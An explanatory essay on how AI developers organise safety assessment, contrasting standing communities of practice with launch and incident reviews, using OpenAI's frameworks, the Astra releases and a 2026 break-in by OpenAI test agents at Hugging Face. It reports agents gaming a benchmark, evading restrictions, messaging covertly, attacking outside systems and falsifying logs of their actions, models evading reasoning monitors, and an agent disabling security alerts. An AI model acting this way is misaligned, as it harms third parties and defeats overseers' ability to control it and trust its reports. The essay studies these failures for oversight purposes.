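# Standing safety communities and triggered safety reviews inside AI developers

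## What are the two designs, and what do they have to assess?

Companies that train large AI models have to find out what those models can do, what happens once people use them, and whether enough of their own staff are working on the dangers. They can organise this work in two ways. Members of a standing group test, read and compare notes all the time. A triggered review begins when a defined event occurs, such as a planned release or an accident, and ends when the reviewers deliver a finding. Direct comparisons of the two designs inside AI developers appear scarce, and much of the argument for either one comes from other fields.

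A hypothetical developer tests whether a new model can break into computer networks, and releases it in March after it fails the harder tests. The next release is due in September. In May, some engineers who want better help with their own programming connect the model to a set of software tools and let it use ten times as much computing power on each answer. Nobody retrains the model, but with these changes it can now carry out an intrusion from start to finish that it could not have completed in March.

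Suppose first that this company relies on reviews before each release. In May, the March review is over, the September review has not begun, and nothing has gone wrong, so nobody has a duty to look. The reviewers find the new ability in late August, when they test the next model and run the old one for comparison. The assessment delay, the time between a risk arising and the developer recognising it, is about three months.

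Suppose instead that a dozen people from the security, training and product teams meet every second Thursday to discuss what models can do to computer networks. In June, an engineer mentions that the model solved a problem he had expected it to fail. A colleague reruns the March tests with the model's new tools attached, and by the end of the month the group knows how the model performs with them. The group may not have the authority to remove the tools, in which case its members must persuade someone who does.

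The case is biased towards the standing group, because the engineer might have skipped the meeting, and a trigger list that included new tools would have caught the change in May. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can adopt to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories promise to run quick, often automated tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, stage of development, the computing power used for training or for each answer, who has access, or what the surrounding tools allow the model to do.

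Other triggers work only if somebody has noticed something. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* must also update their report on a model when its capabilities have changed materially, within a reasonable time after they become aware of the change. In the invented case, nobody was aware of it. A company can't rely on this kind of trigger unless it employs people to watch for such changes.

### Standing groups

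The Thursday group is a community of practice, a group of people from different teams who share a problem, meet regularly and build up common methods and knowledge, usually without formal authority. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger coined the term while studying apprenticeship, where novices learn mostly from journeymen and more advanced apprentices. *Introduction to communities of practice* (Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner, 2015) gives a three-part definition, and a group must meet all three parts.

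The domain is the concern that members share and have some competence in. In the invented case, it is what models can do to computer networks. The community consists of the relationships through which members help one another and learn. Sharing a job title is not enough, so two people who test models in different buildings and never speak do not belong to a community. Members do not have to work together every day, however. The Impressionists met in cafés to discuss their style but often painted alone.

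The practice is the set of tools, stories and ways of handling recurring problems that members build up by doing the work. People who only enjoy the same films share an interest but not a practice. For a safety community inside an AI developer, the practice might include test scripts, a list of ways earlier tests misled people, and the memory that one model's reassuring score came from a broken tool. Members do not always know that they are building it. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner describe nurses who may not have realised that their regular lunches in the hospital cafeteria had become one of their main sources of knowledge about patient care. A practice takes time and repeated contact to develop, so a company cannot produce one just by setting up a mailing list.

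A dedicated safety team is also a standing body, but it differs from a community in how its members are selected. In *Communities of Practice*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Wenger and Snyder (2000) explain that managers choose a team's members for what they can contribute to its goals, whereas a community's members choose themselves. According to Wenger's earlier article of the same title (1998), a team exists for a task and a community for the knowledge its members share. In both articles, a "team" is a project group that disbands when the project ends. A permanent safety team inside an AI developer is closer to what Wenger calls a functional unit, which has a charter and a clear boundary. A community's boundary is loose, and anyone who contributes to the practice is to some degree a member.

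Members of a safety team do safety work as their job, and a manager can tell them to finish a test by Friday. Participating in a community is rarely a member's main job, according to Wenger-Trayner's *Frequently asked questions*. The same guidance recommends keeping participation voluntary, because compulsory attendance tends to turn a community into just another meeting to get through. Communities also lack the legitimacy and budgets of established departments, according to Wenger and Snyder. But a community can reach people whom no safety manager supervises. In the invented case, an engineer with other work to do held the decisive piece of information.

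A permanent committee is a third form of standing group. Its members usually hold their seats because of their office, and a charter states what they may decide. One way to satisfy the *Code of Practice* is to make a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, responsible for overseeing risk management. Committee members answer for decisions, while members of a community answer mainly to one another. Wenger-Trayner describes communities as "learning partnerships and not regulating entities". A committee may also have permanent members without working continuously, for example if it meets four times a year and reads what others choose to send it.

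In practice these forms overlap. In 1998 Wenger called communities of practice "fundamentally self-organizing systems". By 2015 Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner listed as myths the beliefs that communities always organise themselves, that true communities are informal and that they have no leaders. They wrote that most communities need some cultivation. Wenger also distinguished five relationships that a community can have with its organisation. These range from "unrecognized", where even members may not see that they form a group, through "legitimized", where the organisation officially sanctions the community, to "transformative", where the community can redirect the organisation itself. Some communities become departments. Wenger-Trayner advises treating such a department as the core of a wider community, since some of the people who know most may remain outside it. Who chose a group's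 members and what they are allowed to order are therefore better guides to what a company has than the group's name.

### Triggered reviews

A launch review is a triggered review that a model must pass before the developer releases it or gives it wider access. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* commit to doing a full assessment, at the least, before they place a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

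An incident review begins after harm, a safeguard failure, or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An example of a near miss is a filter against dangerous requests that stops working for an hour without anyone exploiting the gap. The event may have happened at another company. Under the *Code of Practice*, serious incidents and near misses that involve a "similar model" can also require a signatory to revise its report.

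A periodic review takes place at fixed intervals, regardless of events, and doesn't fit neatly into either design. The date could count as a trigger, and Samwald and colleagues include time among the possible trigger points, but a date carries no information about the model. Periodic reviews can therefore catch a problem that has set off no alarm, but they may miss one that appears a week after the review until the next is due. Unlike standing work, they don't require anyone to be looking between reviews.

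### Timing and authority

Whether a group is standing or triggered determines when it works, but not what power it has. An advisory group can warn and recommend, but others decide whether to act. A group with binding authority makes decisions that the people building and selling the model have to obey. Either type of group can be given either kind of authority, as these examples illustrate.

| | Advisory | Binding |
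|---|---|---|
| Standing | A community of practice retests models every month and circulates warnings | A permanent committee may restrict a model at any time |
| Triggered | Reviewers study a near miss and send recommendations to management | A launch review can stop a release until its conditions are met |

Most confusion about the two designs comes from comparing a community of practice with a launch review, which differ in both timing and authority. If the launch review stops dangerous releases more often, the reason may be its authority to stop them rather than its timing. A fair test of timing would hold authority constant, for instance by comparing a committee that can intervene on any day with one that can intervene only before a release.

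Binding decisions can also come before or after a model's release. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. If they have not, the remedies include withdrawing or recalling a model already on the market. Who inside the company makes such a decision, and on whose evidence, depends on the company.

Many developers set out part of what has to be assessed in a frontier safety policy, a published protocol for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Most of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A threshold might be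 the ability to give a person with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. The policies typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment.

Besides determining when a review happens, a threshold strengthens reviewers' authority, because it establishes which finding should lead to action before anyone knows how a particular model will score. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, make a similar point about the risk tiers in the EU's code. Developers choose how much risk they will accept, but because they must choose in advance, they cannot loosen the standard just before a release. Thresholds also help an advisory group, because a warning that a model has crossed a line management set last year is harder to dismiss than a warning that the model seems worrying.

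### What there is to assess

Both designs face three rather different objects of assessment: the model's capabilities, the effects of its deployment, and the staffing of safety work.

Capabilities are what a model can do. As in the example above of breaking into a computer network, this usually depends partly on the model's tools, the computing power available for each answer, and how hard the testers try to draw the ability out. Testers who do not try hard enough record a model as weaker than it is, and the *Code of Practice* lists such "under-elicitation" among the uncertainties for which developers must leave a safety margin. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model may have an ability that the testers did not find.

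Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before public release. It makes the timing of a capability assessment even more important. In the invented case, the engineers were using the model internally when it gained its new ability. A review that starts only just before public release may come after months of use inside the company, on machines that hold its code and data.

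The effects of deployment are what happens to people and institutions once a model is in use. For example, a chatbot might answer medical questions well in every test, but after its release many thousands of people might consult it first and see a doctor later than they otherwise would have. Some of them would be worse off because of the delay, even if every answer was correct. Testers can try to predict such an effect before release, but they cannot observe it, because it comes from habits that people form only once they have the model. The evidence has to come from outside the laboratory, through users' complaints, public forums, conversations with the people affected, or independent research.

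Unlike the other subjects of assessment, staffing requires the developer to assess itself. The word has two senses. The first is how many people do safety work and where in the company they sit. A developer might employ eight specialists on biological weapons, all in the research division, and nobody who studies how a new product affects its users. Testing the model would not reveal that gap. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* commit their management bodies to overseeing whether the people responsible for risk have suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Position also matters, and one way of meeting the commitments requires an executive who supports and monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development.

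Staffing in its second sense concerns how the company divides safety work between people and AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent might read every record of a model's behaviour during testing and pass one in a thousand to a human reader. To know whether the agent picks the right ones, the developer has to consider both the agent's capabilities and how many people remain to check it. The *Code of Practice* touches on this division where signatories describe how a model has been or will be used, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If the agent that reads the records is itself a version of the model under test, the two may share blind spots, and adding human readers would then help more than using a faster agent.

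## How does a review triggered by a launch work, and what can it miss?

OpenAI describes its launch review in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

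### From the first test to the decision

The *Preparedness Framework* deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The Critical threshold is for models that create a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous biological agent.

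Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release must go through the review. An AI agent that substantially advances what agents can do also needs the review, even if only OpenAI's staff will use the agent. An existing model needs another review if its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, or if a small update makes it unexpectedly more capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the rules apply.

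These rules might have triggered a review in the hypothetical case where engineers gave a model new tools in May. But somebody would first have had to judge that the tools made the model substantially more capable, and the engineers only wanted help with their programming.

Once a model is under review, staff run automated tests on it. They try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use its strongest settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses a request. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

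The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive might involve experts trying to misuse the model, a laboratory study of whether the model helps people do biological work, or tests by an outside organisation. The group bases its decision on both the scores and how good the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This report lists how the harm could happen, the protection against each route, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. It covers misuse by people separately from harm the model causes by itself. If the worry is that a terrorist will ask for laboratory advice, for example, the report might argue that the model refuses such requests, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only vetted people will have access. The group can then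 recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a permanent committee whose work on releases begins with a trigger. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the group's recommendation and any remaining risk. That executive also has to make the company succeed commercially. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them.

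The thresholds limit that executive's freedom, since a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI would be judging whether it had met them while it was under pressure to release.

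The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The review follows the same basic sequence of automated tests before deployment, further evidence where necessary, and a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must also document the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold, so later reviewers can check for them.

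Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The EU's *Code of Practice* lists more triggers, and the most elaborate part of OpenAI's procedure is still built around a launch.

### Why tie a review to a launch?

A planned launch gives reviewers a deadline and requires a particular person in management to decide whether to go ahead. If the model later causes harm, there is a record of who accepted the risk and on what evidence. A community of practice, by contrast, can discuss a worrying result for months without anyone having to act on it.

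It is also easier to stop a model before launch than after. A delay means the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, but it doesn't disrupt customers, because none have built a business on the model yet. Once the model is public, anyone who wants to withdraw it has to show that the danger justifies the disruption.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model followed the written procedure fairly closely. In August 2026 the company found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for attacks on computer systems and paused work on it, as Constantin reports. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI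 had placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the clearest example of a decision not to launch. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed holding the model back to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

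This is better evidence than a written policy, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. It is weaker evidence of the Safety Advisory Group's power, because leadership chose to hold the model back and the framework would have let it choose otherwise. The new model, released seven weeks after the report, was not safer in every respect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's published safety results, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

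The same results show a less dramatic benefit of testing before release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to users who try to talk them out of their restrictions. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse, which thezvi considers a partial fix.

### Models that work before their launch, or never have one

The *Preparedness Framework* covers some of OpenAI's internal use of a model before its release. A model at the High threshold for cyberattacks needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. For biological weapons, however, a model at the High threshold doesn't need safeguards against misuse until external release, although OpenAI must secure the model itself earlier.

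Outside testing may happen even later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), developers reported whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that all the outside tests of cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) took place before it. Another was that the outside tests finished only after it. The companies reported this themselves in mid-2025, and practice may have changed since, but their answers show that a model can be tested by outsiders before its launch and still have been in broad use inside the company for some time.

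A review triggered by a launch misses models that are never released. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The framework's rule about internal agents might not have helped either, because it applies only to agents that substantially advance what AI can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that underestimates a model may also decide that the model needs no review, and so skip the tests that would have corrected the mistake.

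More models may soon fall into this category. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their companies' unreleased models might never reach the public, Exame reports. Anthropic added that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks.

Internal use is itself a source of evidence, so banning it until the launch review would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. Testers would have struggled to anticipate that misunderstanding. OpenAI acknowledges that such observations have limits, because monitors miss some misbehaviour and its researchers' work differs from its customers'. Still, if a developer never lets its own staff try a model before launch, customers may be the first to discover this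 sort of failure.

### Abilities that appear after the test

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on abilities that may emerge in real use, so a model may be able to do things the test did not find.

Suppose a model completes 40 per cent of a set of simulated intrusions at launch, and the developer treats 50 per cent as a sign of danger. If better tools raise the score to 55 per cent six months later, the launch test was accurate at the time, but the decision based on it is out of date. Reviewers can allow for this by leaving a margin, such as by requiring stronger safeguards from 35 per cent upwards. OpenAI says it applies safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But neither framework states how large the margins are, so outsiders cannot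 tell whether they would cover six months of improvements in tools.

The size of the margin matters because OpenAI also says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If a test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, a low score can help rule that out only if the testers drew out nearly all of that ability or the margin is wide enough to cover what they missed.

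OpenAI can also repeat the review later. Changing how it offers a model, for instance by letting customers train it further, can trigger new reports. But when a customer builds better tools around an unchanged model, a new review depends on OpenAI finding out. The company does promise to do the standing work of watching for new techniques and reassessing its tests as needed.

A model can also distort a test's results if it recognises that it is being tested. When a model deliberately performs below its ability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires testers to find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautiously high estimate of its ability. Models may be recognising tests more often. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra did.

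OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about the test they were taking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behave better when they know someone is watching. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still help to show which of two models was safer, even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. This is only partly reassuring for a launch review, because the reviewers have to decide whether a model is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than its predecessor.

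### Less time to test

A launch date can also leave reviewers with less time. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on the *Preparedness Framework*, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted faster tests that could keep up.

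Heidecke's reply is reasonable but incomplete. If a computer takes an afternoon to run a test that used to take people two weeks, a shorter review may be just as thorough. But the automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI relies on deep dives to check that the proxies are sound. Automation does much less to speed up a laboratory study with human participants. If releases become more frequent and deep dives do not, more of the decisions will rest on proxies that experts last checked against an older model.

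Neither framework guarantees testers a minimum amount of time. OpenAI also asks the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. A tester who needs another three weeks can say so, but leadership decides whether to delay the release.

Since then OpenAI has accepted some costly delays. In August 2026 Constantin reported that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned such run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI now requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models this way, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. Exame reports that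 the company told Axios its safety requirements may delay launches. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI took all these steps after the Hugging Face break-in, when it was under heavy outside scrutiny, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do if testers asked for more time in an uneventful year. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

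### Reviews at three stages

OpenAI responded to some of these problems on 18 November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The table draws on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before it moves to this stage |
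|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet connection | None of the new reviews comes before this stage |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, including replays of past programming sessions |
| External deployment | Customers' tasks and systems | More safety tests, automated attacks, a second look at alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

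This closes much of the gap before launch. Staff can no longer connect a model to the company's own code and messages until it has passed a review, and what they learn by using it informs the decision about public release. But research comes before both reviews, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during research. It would also have come too late for an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞.

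OpenAI has also proposed an earlier trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and is still working out the rules. If it puts the idea into practice, even a model that nobody intends to release would face a review.

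The new stages may do less to protect testing time. The first review has no public launch date, which should help, but OpenAI's researchers want new models for their own work, and every week of testing delays that work. It is also unclear how closely the Safety Advisory Group will be involved, since OpenAI says only that the group may review the decisions at each stage. A review before internal deployment will have less force than a launch review if no specific person or group has to approve the deployment.

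The new stages do least to address growth in a model's abilities after release. They may make the launch test more accurate, because staff will have spent time getting the model to do difficult work before the final review, but they can't account for tools that customers build a year later. After release, OpenAI relies partly on people and AI agents who search across accounts for signs of misuse. They can discover a new ability when someone abuses it, but they would find little sign of one that nobody has abused yet.

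## What do developers learn from reviews after incidents?

Before a launch, reviewers have to imagine what could go wrong, but after an incident they have logs, dates and sometimes an identifiable victim. Managers are also more willing to listen. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well documented case. OpenAI changed a great deal after the break-in, but its staff had seen several warnings in the weeks before it.

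### From alarm to follow-up

An incident review has six steps: detection, triage, containment, root-cause analysis, corrective action and follow-up. Suppose a chatbot's filter against dangerous requests stops working for an hour. An alarm or an employee detects the failure. In triage, whoever is on call decides how serious it is and who needs to know. Containment means keeping the problem from getting worse, for instance by taking the chatbot offline. Investigators look for the root cause, the condition that has to change to prevent a repeat. A faulty update may have broken the filter, but the deeper cause may be a rule that lets engineers change the filter without testing it. The corrective action would be to change that rule, and the follow-up, perhaps three months later, would be to check whether engineers obey the new one.

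A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the person on call treats the failure as a brief outage, nobody will ask why it happened. If investigators stop at the faulty update, engineers will repair it but leave the rule unchanged. Follow-up is especially easy to skip, because by then the filter works and everyone has other work to do.

Evidence from other fields suggests that people perform better after reviewing what went well and what went badly. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. With that improvement, a middling group would outperform about three-quarters of the groups that had no debrief. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found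 a somewhat larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies.

Debriefing studies are good evidence that participants learn from a debrief, but much weaker evidence that a company does. In a typical study, the same people soon do a similar task again. An AI developer's next incident may involve a different model, and the people on call may not have attended the debrief.

### Eight weeks of warnings

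In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test asks an AI agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to pass the test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

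| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using an internal software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop |
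| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service | They took it offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to evidence linking its agents to the break-in | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

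Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside its own network. The next day, OpenAI staff connected that activity to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials. The assessment delay was nine days from the start of the break-in, or about eight weeks from when OpenAI's staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions.

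The response of 5 July is the most instructive part because, by ordinary standards, it went fairly well. Within two days the responders had contained the problem, found and closed a flaw, and told the software's maker. But they focused on the compromised server and did not establish why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging notes. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen such activity in May, and responders had identified a message board on 27 June. About a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again and set up another board.

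A community of practice might have brought these observations together, provided that the people who had seen the board thought it worth mentioning.

Near misses are easy to dismiss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who failed. In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier missions had survived such weather were more willing to take the risk. The same odds of damage felt less dangerous to them, even though they did not think the odds were lower.

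OpenAI's responders may have made the same mistake. As far as they knew on 5 July, the agents had disrupted an internal service and harmed nobody outside the company. The comparison is limited because Dillon and Tinsley studied individuals making hypothetical choices. The responders may instead have resumed the tests because they didn't understand what they had found. Better information would correct that misunderstanding, but it would do less for people who know the odds and have stopped worrying about them.

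### Two reports on one incident

On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI did not settle on a single cause for the Hugging Face incident. Its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents that cheated, persisted with tasks they couldn't solve, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. The test also contributed, because many of the agents were stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

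OpenAI also found gaps in its own precautions. It had run these tests without its monitors or some of the protections in the versions its customers use. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the outside analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

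The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's summary describes the same false belief, so the accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

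*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses the general difficulty of interpreting a single case. An organisation that has had only one serious accident can't compare it with others, but it can study the accident in more detail, hear from people who interpret it differently, and consider what nearly happened. The danger is that everyone will agree on a wrong explanation. A shared explanation helps people act together, but their agreement isn't evidence that it will predict the next accident.

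The outside researchers from METR and Redwood added a second interpretation and also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to clear up their questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set. But in roughly 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the account of their own actions. There was also so much material that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable.

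OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine less than they had access to. Their assignment covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so nobody independent examined why nothing came of the observation in May or whether the remedies would work.

OpenAI has published little on the first of those questions. Its technical report acknowledges that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says "should have". OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, and it promises further review. The documents describe the agents' behavior in detail but don't say whether the team in May reported what it saw, or to whom.

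Hospitals have had similar trouble with root-cause analysis, which they adopted from engineering. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues criticise the search for a single root cause, because accidents usually have several. They also describe investigators who lack time or independence, remedies too weak to reduce the danger, and organisations that never find out whether a remedy worked. OpenAI avoided the mistake of looking for a single cause. The outsiders could not help it find out whether its remedies worked, because checking them was not part of their job.

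METR has since called for independent investigations with a broader scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions they would answer, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. One of OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators also partly fills the gap. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

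### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but six days later they found another version still running. A company may not know everywhere a model is in use, even when it is determined to contain a problem.

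The pauses in training followed the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra was nearing the Critical threshold at about the same time, which would have required stronger safeguards anyway. The break-in probably made the changes faster and more extensive, but it is hard to say by how much.

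OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. Under the most important new rule, the company expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as serious enough, they would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alarm was false.

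OpenAI requires this monitoring for tests that use tools as well as for training. It also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who may stop a run, and who may approve restarting it. These changes address the failures in May and June more directly than fixing another software flaw would have.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour in old records. It would be fairer to test them on an incident that nobody had yet studied.

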